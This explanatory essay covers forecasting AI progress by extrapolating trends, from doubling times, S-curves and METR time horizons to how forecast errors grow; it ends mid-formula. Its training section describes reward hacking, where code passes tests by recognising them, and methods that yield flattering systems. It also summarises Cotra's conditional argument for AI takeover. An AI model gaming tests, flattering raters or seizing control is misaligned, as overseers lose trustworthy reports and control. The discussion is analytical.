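# Forecasting AI by extrapolating current research trends: when it works and when it fails

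## What extrapolating a research trend means

Extrapolation means estimating values beyond the range of the available observations. In forecasting, it usually means extending a past pattern into the future. To forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI), researchers plot how some quantity has grown, such as the computing power used to train an AI system, and extend the line. Governments and AI companies draw on such forecasts to judge how long they have to prepare for more capable systems.

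Armstrong (2001), in *Extrapolation for Time-Series and Cross-Sectional Data*, defines pure extrapolation as a forecast based only on past values of the variable. This assumes that the variable will keep behaving as it has so far. Naive extrapolation similarly carries a past pattern forward without a model of what causes it. It is called "naive" because it lacks such a model, but a forecaster who doesn't know why a quantity grows may still correctly predict its value next year.

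### Extending a number and extending a method

Naive extrapolation in AI takes two forms, one of which is extending a numerical trend. If the best score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI models, has doubled every year for three years, the forecaster predicts that it will double again. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and human researchers checked, describes how the research organisations Epoch AI and METR do this with benchmark scores, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and time horizons (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate). The report cites as strengths that the data are observable and that similar extrapolations, such as Moore's law for computer chips,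 have done reasonably well. Its main reservation is that the approach assumes continuity, so it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

The other form, method extrapolation, means predicting what a current training method would produce if developers scaled it up and otherwise left it unchanged. For example, today's training rewards answers that human raters like, so the same training with far more computing power would yield a system that is extremely good at producing answers raters like, whether or not they are true. The forecast describes a kind of system, usually without a number or date. Whether the description is right depends on how the training works.

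### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training begins with text prediction. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. A procedure called gradient descent then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next word more probable. After a very large number of these adjustments, the network can continue almost any text, whether or not the text is sound. Developers usually then train it on examples of good answers, and after that use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and further adjustments make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a group of people or a second network trained to predict people's ratings.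 For mathematics and programming, it is often an automatic check that compares the result with a known solution or runs the code against tests.

Training makes whatever earned a high score more likely, so the developers' purpose affects the adjustments only as far as the grader captures it. A program that passes the tests by recognising them, without doing the job, scores as well as one that does the job. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for earning a high training or test score in a way the designers did not want.

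### Intentions, methods and outcomes

Arguments about the future of AI often fail to distinguish between what researchers intend, what their current methods would produce if scaled up, and what people will build. These can differ. For example, a company may intend to build an honest assistant but use a method that would produce a flattering one at larger scale. It may then notice the problem, change the method, and sell something else.

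*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines misalignment as an AI system knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. This definition is useful only because a method can produce results its users didn't want.

The gap between method and outcome is easier to overlook. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has written widely on AI forecasts, handles it with unusual care. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, considers a single large network that developers train on many kinds of task, by reinforcement learning on human feedback and other measures of performance. She argues that AI systems would more likely than not take control from humanity if three assumptions all hold:

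- companies race to train the most powerful models they can;
- the method keeps working as models grow and tasks get harder;
- companies take only basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She finds the assumption about the method plausible enough to examine. She adopts the assumptions about racing and precautions without claiming that they are true, and writes that the whole scenario is "not my mainline picture". She does this because conversations about takeover tend to drift towards how people would respond to warning signs. That question is about what people will build, and answering it would not show what the method would do if nobody responded.

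Cotra's claim is therefore a conditional forecast: it states what will happen if a named condition holds and does not say that the condition will hold. To get from there to an ordinary forecast takes more information. If *T* is the outcome and *C* the condition, then

P(*T*) = P(*T* | *C*) × P(*C*) + P(*T* | not *C*) × P(not *C*).

If, hypothetically, the condition has a 20% chance of holding and the outcome has a 60% chance when it does, this route adds 12 percentage points to the outcome's total probability. Anyone who quotes the 60% as the chance of the outcome has assumed the condition without saying so. If someone rejects the 60% because companies will surely be careful, they are disputing the 20%, P(*C*), rather than the conditional claim.

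Present methods may still bear on what people will build, because powerful AI could arrive before researchers replace them. If it takes longer, researchers have more opportunity to change the method, and scaling up present training becomes a worse guide to the systems that arrive. Shah and colleagues find it plausible that developers will have powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that developers can easily add to the current training process. They also assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capabilities will not jump when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. Progress could still be fast in calendar time under this assumption, since the inputs themselves may rise faster and faster.

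### Linear growth, exponential growth and doubling time

To extrapolate a number, a forecaster has to choose a curve. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount in every period, and exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. Suppose a score rises from 10 to 20 in one year. A year later, it would reach 30 with linear growth and 40 with exponential growth. Five years after the start, the two forecasts would be 60 and 320, and 320 is impossible if the score is a percentage. Early data may not show such a limit, just as a baby's first months of weight gain don't show its adult weight.

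Exponential growth by a factor *g* per year, from a starting value *N*₀, follows the formula

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × *g*^*t*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log *N*(*t*) = log *N*₀ + *t* × log *g*,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope log *g*. This is why forecasters like to draw such trends on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios and the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Exponential growth looks straight on that scale, and a ruler is enough to extend it.

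The doubling time of an exponentially growing quantity is the time it takes to double. If the quantity grows by a factor of *g* each year, its doubling time in years, *T*, satisfies *g*^*T* = 2, so *T* = log 2 / log *g*. Sarma and colleagues report that the training compute of frontier models, the most advanced of their day, has grown roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Fourfold growth gives a doubling time of log 2 / log 4, or half a year. Sixfold growth gives log 2 / log 6, or about 0.39 years, which is a little under five months.

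A doubling time depends on the years used to estimate it. In his course chapter *Zeroth and First Order Forecasting*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt estimates that the computation behind the largest AI experiments grew around tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. In a footnote, he compares two later record holders, the language models Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM, and gets about twofold a year. Two models are very few to fit a trend to. Over three years, the tenfold rate implies a thousandfold increase and the twofold rate an eightfold one. The RAND range lies in between, at 64 to 216 times.

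### The alternatives to extending a trend

Forecasters have alternatives to extending a trend. The simplest is the no-change forecast, which repeats the latest value. Statisticians call this the naïve method, although naive extrapolation in the wider sense usually projects change. Another alternative is to judge a new case by a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Steinhardt gives the example of a student who thinks through a homework assignment problem by problem and expects it to take seven hours, although the last three assignments each took between 12 and 16. The average of the earlier assignments is the better guide, because people regularly underestimate how long their own tasks will take.

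Steinhardt groups both alternatives under zeroth-order forecasting, which assumes that the world is roughly constant. First-order forecasting assumes that the rate of change is roughly constant, and draws a line through recent data. The terms come from the mathematics of approximation. If *f*(*t*) is today's value and *f*′(*t*) its present rate of change, the two forecasts for a time *h* ahead are

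zeroth order: *f*(*t* + *h*) ≈ *f*(*t*)

first order: *f*(*t* + *h*) ≈ *f*(*t*) + *h* × *f*′(*t*).

Applied to the logarithm of a quantity, the first-order forecast is exponential growth.

Which of them does better depends on the case. Steinhardt asks his students to predict the number of deportations from the United States in 2018, given the yearly figures from 2001 to 2016. The true number was 337,287. Simple arithmetic on the earlier figures gives the following forecasts.

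| Forecast for 2018 | Value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change from 2016 | 332,227 | −1.5% |
| Average of 2012 to 2016 | 382,210 | +13.3% |
| Straight line from 2013 through 2016 | 265,524 | −21.3% |
| Straight line from 2001 through 2016 | 351,320 | +4.2% |

The no-change forecast is the most accurate, and the two straight lines differ by about 86,000 only because they start in different years. Steinhardt picked this case to show zeroth-order forecasting at its best, so it is not evidence about forecasting in general. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the ranking was reversed. At the end of February 2020, a line through recent British case numbers pointed upwards, and a line through their logarithms fitted better and predicted many more cases by mid-March. People who expected the end of March to look like the middle of February were badly wrong. The choice of quantity also mattered a lot,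 because a line through the number of available intensive-care beds would have shown almost nothing.

Extrapolating a trend in one quantity can conflict with assuming that another will stay constant. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year from 2015 to 2020, and Steinhardt calculates that at this rate Tesla would make up more than half of the US economy by 2035. He guesses that the economy's makeup will stay roughly the same and that Tesla's growth will slow. For the pandemic, he chooses the trend instead. He leaves his students to work out which kind of forecast to prefer when the two conflict. Choosing requires knowing something about what drives each quantity, beyond the data series themselves.

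The remaining alternative is to reason from causes. The causes of a trend are called its drivers, and in AI they include computing power, data and better algorithms. Armstrong illustrates the approach with American petrol prices, which rose sharply between 1979 and 1981. Pure extrapolation in 1981 would have predicted further rapid rises. Armstrong attributes the jump to collusion among oil producers, which economists generally expect to break down. He therefore draws a line from the 1981 price back to the long-term trend by 1987, and finds that this forecast would have worked well up to 1997. He denies that this is hindsight, because the economist Julian Simon had predicted in 1981 that real resource prices would fall. Simon's prediction supports the direction of the forecast, but the six-year return to trend comes from a rule that Armstrong and a colleague published in 1992, ten years into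 the period the forecast covers. The accuracy of the path is therefore weaker evidence for the approach than it looks.

Reasoning from causes also fails when the supposed causes are wrong or the experts who supply them have something to gain. Armstrong therefore recommends pure extrapolation when the forecaster knows little, the situation is stable, or expert judgement is likely to be biased, but calls it dangerous when much is changing.

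### What makes a forecast reliable

A method for forecasting AI trends is reliable if its errors are small at a stated distance into the future, its stated uncertainty is accurate, and it does better than the alternatives. The distance must be stated because a method that works well one year ahead may be useless ten years ahead. For quantities that grow exponentially, the sensible measure of error is a ratio, because a forecast that is too high by a factor of two is one doubling time early, whatever the absolute numbers.

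A forecast's uncertainty is honest if, for example, its 95% ranges contain the actual value 95% of the time. Armstrong reports a study of telephone sales in three Michigan cities in which the forecasters' 95% ranges contained only 81% of the actual values. The forecasters had based the ranges on how well their model fitted past data. When they used the errors of earlier real forecasts instead, the ranges contained 95% of the actual values.

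Comparing a forecasting method with alternatives helps avoid trusting it just because it is sophisticated. The textbook section *Some simple forecasting methods* uses the no-change forecast and the plain average as benchmarks for more elaborate techniques, which are not always more accurate. In one competition that Armstrong cites, with 29 monthly series, the well-known Box-Jenkins method had a median error 17% greater than that of a naive forecast.

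Method extrapolation is harder to hold to this standard because it seldom yields a number, and if its condition is never met, no later observation can show whether it was right. Researchers can still check whether earlier claims of the same kind came true as developers scaled a method up, and whether the predicted behaviour already appears in weaker form in existing models.

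## Why early growth does not show where growth will end

Forecasters who extend a growth trend usually know that the growth must stop at some level, but early data contain almost no information about what that level is. The standard illustration is a baby's weight, because everyone knows that the rapid early gain slows down by adulthood.

The World Health Organization's *Weight-for-age BOYS* table gives the median boy's weight as 3.3 kg at birth and 6.4 kg at three months. A typical ten-year-old boy weighs about 31 kg. A forecaster who assumed that the boy would keep gaining 3.1 kg every three months would expect him to weigh about 127 kg at age ten (3.3 + 40 × 3.1, since ten years contain 40 three-month periods). A forecaster who assumed that his weight would double every three months, as it nearly did in the first three, would expect about 3.6 trillion kg (3.3 × 2^40).

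| Age | Median boy | Straight line | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.4 kg | 6.4 kg | 6.6 kg |
| 6 months | 7.9 kg | 9.5 kg | 13.2 kg |
| 12 months | 9.6 kg | 15.7 kg | 52.8 kg |
| 20 months | 11.3 kg | 24.0 kg | 335 kg |
| 10 years | about 31 kg | 127 kg | 3.6 trillion kg |

At three months, the straight-line and doubling forecasts differ by 0.2 kg. At ten years, the straight-line forecast is too high by a factor of four, and the doubling forecast by a factor of more than 100 billion.

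The journalist Kelsey Piper (2024), in *Two ways to go wrong in predicting AI*, describes a joke that sceptics use against people who expect larger AI models to keep getting better. In the joke, a baby's weight is forecast to reach 7.5 trillion pounds, which is 6.8 pounds doubled 40 times. People who expect continued improvement mock the sceptics in turn with the example of solar power. Solar installations grew by about 25% a year for more than a decade, while the International Energy Agency often predicted that they would level off or even decline. Piper thinks the agency would have done better by extending the trend line. She concludes that neither drawing trend lines nor mocking them can settle whether AI models will keep improving.

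Hans Rosling, a Swedish physician and statistician, described the "straight line instinct" in *Factfulness*, a book he wrote with his son and daughter-in-law. It is the instinct to assume that a line on a chart will continue straight, and his main example was the belief that the world's population will just keep growing. *The Straight Line Instinct*, a page from Gapminder, the foundation the three started, gives the example of children, who don't keep growing as fast as they did in their first six months and whose parents don't expect them to. The page also lists doubling lines among the shapes a trend can take, along with S-bends, slides and humps. Rosling's rule therefore also applies to drawing a straight line through a quantity that is doubling, and it doesn't imply that growth is about to slow.

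### What parents know and AI forecasters don't

Parents avoid the mistake because they know much more than two weights. They have a reference class of other children they have seen grow up, nearly all of whom stopped growing at a broadly similar size. They also know something about the causes of growth. The webcomic xkcd applied the same error to height and found that a child who kept growing at its first-month rate of 4.4 cm a month would be 5.8 metres tall at ten. Such a child would weigh over a tonne, and its bones couldn't support it, because weight rises with the cube of height and bone strength only with the square. An engineer could reject the forecast for that reason without ever having seen an adult.

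The baby's monthly weights also show that his growth is already slowing when the forecaster draws the line. The median boy gains 1.2 kg in his first month, 1.1 kg in his second, and 0.8 kg in his third.

Nobody has watched a technology like today's language models reach maturity, so forecasters compare AI with other technologies, which have followed different paths. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, recounts how the record for the fastest aircraft rose through three or four generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h. Solar power, by contrast, has so far kept growing. A forecaster will expect AI to plateau if they compare it with aircraft and to keep growing if they compare it with solar power, and the AI data do not show which comparison is right.

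Forecasters also understand only some of the causes of growth. Alexander notes that they know how data centres work and what they cost, but not how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data, or why larger models improve as regularly as they do. Piper added in 2024 that nobody could measure general reasoning well enough to plot its growth. METR's time horizons, published in 2025, partly address that problem by giving sceptics and believers a common data series to argue about.

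### The ceiling in the logistic formula

Both camps in this argument can accept that AI progress follows an S-curve, or sigmoid. This is growth that starts out nearly exponential, passes an inflection point, where it stops speeding up and begins to slow, and levels off at a ceiling. The most common version is the logistic curve,

*N*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + exp(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the date of the inflection, when the curve stands at exactly half its ceiling. The same curve follows from a rule about the speed of growth, which Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, use to explain why it is so hard to forecast:

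*N*′(*t*) = *r* × *N*(*t*) × (1 − *N*(*t*)/*K*).

The part *r* × *N*(*t*) produces exponential growth. The bracket is the damping term, which stays close to 1 while *N* is small compared with *K* and falls to 0 as *N* approaches *K*. Early on, the damping term has almost no effect, so early measurements contain almost no information about it.

The formula shows exactly what is missing. Long before *t*₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 beside it hardly matters, and

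*N*(*t*) ≈ *K* × exp(*r*(*t* − *t*₀)) = [*K* × exp(−*r* × *t*₀)] × exp(*r* × *t*).

This is exponential growth from a starting value equal to the square bracket. The early data determine *r*, the slope on a logarithmic scale, and the value of the bracket, but not *K* and *t*₀ separately. Doubling the ceiling *K* and moving the inflection *t*₀ later by one doubling time leaves the bracket unchanged, so the curve fits the early data as well as before.

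The table compares a hypothetical quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year with two logistic curves, one with a ceiling of a thousand and the other with a ceiling of a million. The difference between unlimited and limited growth appears late.

| Year | Exponential | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 32.0 | 31.0 | 32.0 |
| 7 | 128 | 113 | 128 |
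| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

After five years, a forecaster would have to measure the quantity to within about 3% to tell a ceiling of a thousand from no ceiling. In general, a logistic curve falls short of the matching exponential by the fraction *N*/*K*, so at 10% of the ceiling it is 10% low. If measurements are only good to about 10%, a forecaster cannot detect the ceiling until the quantity has reached about a tenth of it, a little over three doubling times before the inflection. For a quantity that doubles every seven months, that is less than two years' notice.

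By the same arithmetic, even a rough outside estimate of the ceiling is useful. An error by a factor of 1,000 in *K* shifts the inflection by only ten doubling times, or just under six years at seven months each. Sometimes a forecaster knows *K* exactly. A score given as a percentage of tasks solved cannot exceed 100%, whereas a time horizon has no such maximum. But 100% is only the limit of the test, and the ability it measures may keep growing.

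Three perfect measurements would be enough to determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling, but Sandberg and colleagues argue that nobody can know beforehand that a process is logistic. They construct a sigmoid whose damping term stays at exactly 1 until the quantity reaches half its ceiling and then begins to fall. Below that halfway point, such curves are identical for every ceiling, so even infinitely many perfect measurements taken there would not show which one the process is following.

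### Where fitted S-curves put the bend

A computer can still fit an S-curve to early data, but the result may be wrong. In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier fitted S-curves to data she had generated from an S-curve with some random error added, so the right kind of curve was guaranteed. The fit was very bad during the exponential phase and still wrong in the nearly straight middle phase, with more than 40 points available. It found the right curve only after the data had begun to level off, when a forecaster has little need for it.

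The forecasts also tend to err in one direction, by placing the inflection too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve to the case numbers as the outbreak went on. Until the real inflection arrived, the fitted inflection tended to lie close to the date of the forecast. They report the same pattern in published forecasts, where the inflection is usually close to the present and the ceiling is highly uncertain. One peer-reviewed paper of July 2020 predicted that the Covid-19 pandemic would peak in late October of that year and infect 14.12 million people worldwide. When Sandberg and colleagues wrote in 2021, there had already been at least ten times as many cases.

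Part of the cause is probably random error. When data are still nearly exponential, any visible bend comes from noise. The best-fitting curve levels off just after the last few points if those points happen to be low. When they happen to be high, the best fit shows no ceiling, and the forecaster may well publish an exponential instead.

Knowing that growth has a ceiling doesn't help much in predicting when it will stop. The amount of oil in the ground is finite, and the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have predicted an imminent peak ever since, but Sandberg and colleagues found that production had kept rising. Piper points out that everyone knew Covid-19 could infect at most the whole population, but outbreaks usually levelled off far below that because people changed their behaviour.

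### An S-curve fitted to AI time horizons

METR estimates AI models' time horizons by testing them on tasks that skilled people have timed. It found that these horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. It also considered an S-curve, but put the inflection far in the future. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani) fitted a single logistic curve, a type of S-curve, to METR's results for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). This curve's inflection fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper's publication. A second analysis in the paper combined separate S-curves for a model's basic abilities and its reasoning.

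METR had supported the exponential with an *R*² of 0.98, meaning that a straight line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithms of the time horizons. But the baby's first four monthly weights, from birth to three months, give an *R*² of 0.97 by the same method, even though his growth was slowing throughout. METR's series is much better evidence because it covers more than 11 doublings, while the baby's covers less than one. Still, a high *R*² shows that growth has been close to exponential so far, and the early part of an S-curve with a distant ceiling would look the same.

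Ge and colleagues compared the two curves by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between a curve and the models' measured time horizons. The error was 27.37 for the sigmoid and 339.93 for METR's exponential. They give no unit, but the size of the figures suggests that the time horizons were in minutes, which would make the typical errors about 5 and 18 minutes.

These numbers don't show that the sigmoid is the better description, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to the raw time horizons, while METR fitted its line to their logarithms. Suppose a curve is too high by a factor of two for one model with a time horizon of 2 minutes and for another with 120 minutes. The gaps are 2 and 120 minutes, and their squares are 4 and 14,400, so a fit to the raw times depends almost entirely on the second model. On a logarithmic scale, both gaps are one doubling and count equally.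 The few newest models therefore dominate the sigmoid's fit, while GPT-2 counts as much as GPT-5 in METR's. Scoring both curves on raw times favours the sigmoid because it was optimised for them.

The sigmoid would have fit at least as well as the exponential on any data. A logistic curve approaches an exponential as its ceiling and inflection date move further away together, so the best sigmoid for the raw times can't have a larger squared error on those times than METR's curve or any other exponential. Only the size of the gap in error could be informative, and it combines the effect of the sigmoid's extra parameter with the effect of fitting the curves to different targets. Ge and colleagues call the comparison unfair because of the different targets and because they scored both curves on the data used to fit them. A fairer test would fit both curves on the same scale and score them on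 models released later.

### The models that came afterwards

Later models soon provided a test of the sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so this one implied that time horizons would level off at twice their fitted value for June 2025. METR's January 2026 table lists 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the supposed inflection. Even if the curve had already reached 214 minutes in June, its ceiling would be only about seven hours.

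METR then measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March. The comparison is rough because METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks, and it had revised its tasks since the results that Ge and colleagues used. But both values are far above the highest ceiling. Extrapolating from GPT-5 with METR's seven-month doubling time would also have given much too low a value for February 2026, about six and a half hours.

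Within weeks, *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), published by the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, said that the preprint had been effectively debunked by models that OpenAI and Anthropic released the same day, which continued the exponential trend. This is a fair criticism of the fitted sigmoid but less fair to Ge and colleagues. They had said that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They did show that 15 data points were compatible with two very different futures. The later models showed that the sigmoid was as fragile as the exponential.

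Elsewhere they went further, writing that the data do not support exponential growth even over short periods and concluding that growth is "plateauing or possibly linear". Data that can't distinguish two curves don't support either conclusion. They chose a firmer title for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. The abstract repeats that the inflection has already passed and that the aim is to show fragility, and it also calls for more rigorous evaluation of AI forecasts.

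Alexander's reply to Ge and colleagues accepts that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid, but disputes that the bend is likely to come just when someone analyses the trend. Besides the Wharton team's curve and the solar forecasts, he cites United Nations demographers, who repeatedly predicted that the decline in various countries' birth rates would slow, but the rates kept falling as before.

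He picked these cases because the forecasters predicted a slowdown too early, so the cases can't show how often such predictions are wrong. Aircraft speed, one of his own examples, did stop rising, and someone who had predicted this at the right time would have been laughed at for the same reasons. The simulations by Sandberg and colleagues support him better than his examples do, because in them the fitted inflection points drift towards the present even though nobody has selected the cases.

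Alexander asks anyone who predicts a plateau in AI to explain what will cause it, with estimates for factors such as data centre construction and algorithmic improvement. He thinks someone without such a model should fall back on a rule of thumb that estimates how long a trend will last from how long it has already lasted. The same demand applies to anyone who predicts that growth will continue to some distant level, since the early data don't rule out a ceiling below it.

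## How forecast errors grow with distance

Even if the trend continues and the forecaster has picked the right kind of curve, the forecast will be off, because the measured growth rate is only an estimate and chance events keep pushing the quantity up or down. Both errors grow as the forecast extends further into the future. Researchers have measured how quickly they grow using the costs of older technologies, which have much longer records than AI.

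### Tests on the costs of past technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) uses yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, with records of 10 to 39 years. The researchers tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means they picked a past year, fitted a formula only to earlier data, and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed. Repeating this for all possible years and several formulas gave 37,745 forecast errors.

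Nagy and colleagues compared formulas for forecasting cost, including a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage every year, and Wright's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A formula that combined the two fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that they dropped it from the comparison.

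Each error is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between actual and forecast cost, ignoring its sign. The square root of this error started between 0.16 and 0.19 and rose roughly linearly, by about 0.025 for each year ahead. With a starting value of 0.17, a typical forecast is off by 9% after one year, 50% after ten years and a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested the two laws on 51 products and again found that they performed alike. When production grows at a steady rate, as it did for most of these products, a forecast based on production is the same as one based on time. Training compute for AI has also grown so steadily that it is hard to tell from past data whether progress follows compute or time.

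The choice of technologies may make extrapolation look better than it is. Technologies that failed early seldom leave ten years of cost data. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly over the whole record, which excluded nuclear electricity because its cost had risen. A forecaster halfway through the record could not have known which technologies would qualify. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results do not depend on which data they include. Even so, their tests are better evidence about how far improving technologies stray from their trends than about whether a new technology will keep improving.

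### The error of a random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond explain the growth of errors with a simple model, the random walk with drift. Let *y*(*t*) be the logarithm of a cost, or of any other quantity, in year *t*. Each year it changes by a constant amount μ, called the drift, plus a random shock *n*(*t*) with variance σ²:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*).

If the logarithm of a quantity has constant drift, the quantity grows or declines exponentially. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year the quantity resumes growing from a lower level.

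The forecaster doesn't know μ and estimates it by averaging the last *m* yearly changes. If m̂ is this average, the forecast for τ years ahead is *y*(*t*) + τ × m̂. Subtracting it from the actual value gives

error = τ × (μ − m̂) + [*n*(*t* + 1) + … + *n*(*t* + τ)].

The square bracket contains τ independent shocks, so its variance is τ × σ². The average of *m* changes has variance σ²/*m*, and multiplying the average by τ multiplies its variance by τ². Past shocks distort m̂ but have no connection with future shocks, so the two variances add up:

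variance of the error = σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*).

| Yearly changes used (*m*) | Years ahead (τ) | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1.2 σ² | 1.1 σ |
| 20 | 1 | 1.05 σ² | 1.0 σ |
| 5 | 10 | 30 σ² | 5.5 σ |
| 20 | 10 | 15 σ² | 3.9 σ |

Adding fifteen years of data to an initial five makes little difference to a one-year forecast but halves the error variance of a ten-year forecast. With only five past yearly changes, misjudging the drift accounts for two thirds of the ten-year variance, and random yearly changes account for the rest. The two sources of error are equal when τ = *m*, meaning the forecast reaches as far ahead as the data reach back. Beyond that point, the misjudged drift dominates and errors grow almost in proportion to distance.

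A short series also gives a poor estimate of σ. Farmer and Lafond allow for this by using Student's t distribution, which gives large errors more probability than the normal distribution. Their 95% range for a forecast ten years ahead extends about 15 times the estimated σ in each direction with five past changes, and about 8 times with twenty.

Many AI series are only a few years long. The drift is estimated by the average yearly change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. If the measurements are accurate, testing more models within those years improves the estimate of σ but not the estimate of the drift, which only a longer record can improve.

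Suppose a hypothetical AI measure has doubled every seven months, on average, for seven years, with yearly shocks whose standard deviation is half a doubling. If the forecaster knows that standard deviation, the 95% range extends by a factor of 2 in each direction after one year, 7 after five years and 28 after ten. But a factor of 28 is only 4.8 doublings, which take less than three years at that pace. A forecast of a fast trend can therefore be far off about the level in a given year but much closer about when the measure will reach a given level. These figures assume that the underlying growth rate stays constant.

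Forecasters more often fit a regression line, which treats each year's deviation as temporary. Shocks then don't accumulate, so the forecast looks more certain than it would under a random walk. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short distances. When Lafond and colleagues fitted regressions of cost on production, about half showed a standard warning sign that the close fit might be spurious. A high *R*² for an AI trend is therefore a poor guide to how wide the forecast range should be.

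### How well the formula describes real errors

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on five yearly changes (*m* = 5). They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors from products as different as milk and transistors. The squared errors grew with distance τ roughly as τ + τ²/*m*, but were about twice as large as the formula predicts.

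Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to shocks that carry over from one year to the next. A model in which 63% of each year's shock recurs the following year matched the errors well at almost all distances. Because they chose the 63% to get this match, it tests only whether the model correctly predicts how the errors grow over twenty years, not how large they are. The carry-over estimated from the individual series was only about 25%, which would make the predicted errors too small. A forecaster who uses the simple formula should widen its ranges by a factor of the square root of two, or about 40%.

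Forecasts improved when Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to the 16 yearly changes they tested in detail. This suggests that rates of improvement were stable enough for old data to stay useful. They also found that technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, with about 7.6 points more volatility for each extra 10 percentage points of yearly improvement. If AI behaves similarly, its rapid growth is a reason to use wider forecast ranges.

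Even a long record leaves a lot of uncertainty. Farmer and Lafond forecast the price of solar modules from 33 yearly changes, over which the price fell by an average of about 10% a year. The trend implied that the price would fall by more than four fifths between 2013 and 2030, but they gave a probability of about 5% that it would not fall at all.

### Extrapolation against expert judgement

Experts know things that a cost series doesn't contain, such as which factories companies are building. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Jing Meng and colleagues tested whether this knowledge helps by comparing structured surveys of experts with four statistical methods that extrapolate past costs as a function of either time or production. The six energy technologies they covered were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and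 two kinds of electrolysis cell for making hydrogen. They made the statistical forecasts as if from various past years, then compared these and the experts' forecasts with the costs observed in 2019.

The statistical methods did better than the experts. The median forecasts from these methods were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to Meng and her co-authors in *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by the Italian climate research centre CMCC. The methods' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile were much more likely to contain the actual cost. For costs in 2030, the experts again mostly gave narrower ranges than the statistical methods.

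Median forecasts from both approaches were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that policies and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, making costs fall faster than one would expect from past data. They caution against generalising, because the test covered few technologies and at most ten years. The six cases are also not fully independent, since one change in energy policy could have affected most of them by 2019.

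In 2020, wind power experts expected costs in 2050 to be 50% lower than experts had predicted in 2015, according to *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, published by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Actual costs had fallen much faster in those five years than the 2015 survey had predicted.

Experts may do better when asked to rate a technology's characteristics than when asked for a forecast. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation has to be customised. The researchers then looked up how quickly costs had fallen for technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. This method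 combines judgement with a reference class, and it can work for a technology too new to have its own trend.

### Damped trends

The method statisticians call the damped trend lets growth fade gradually, a compromise between extending a trend in full and expecting no change. Everette Gardner devised it while working for the US Navy. He later recalled worrying about forecasts that overestimated demand for spare parts and led to excess stocks. Gardner and McKenzie published the method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985).

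The forecaster first estimates the current level *L* and the current growth per period *b*, giving recent observations more weight. The forecast for *h* periods ahead is

*L* + (φ + φ² + … + φ^*h*) × *b*,

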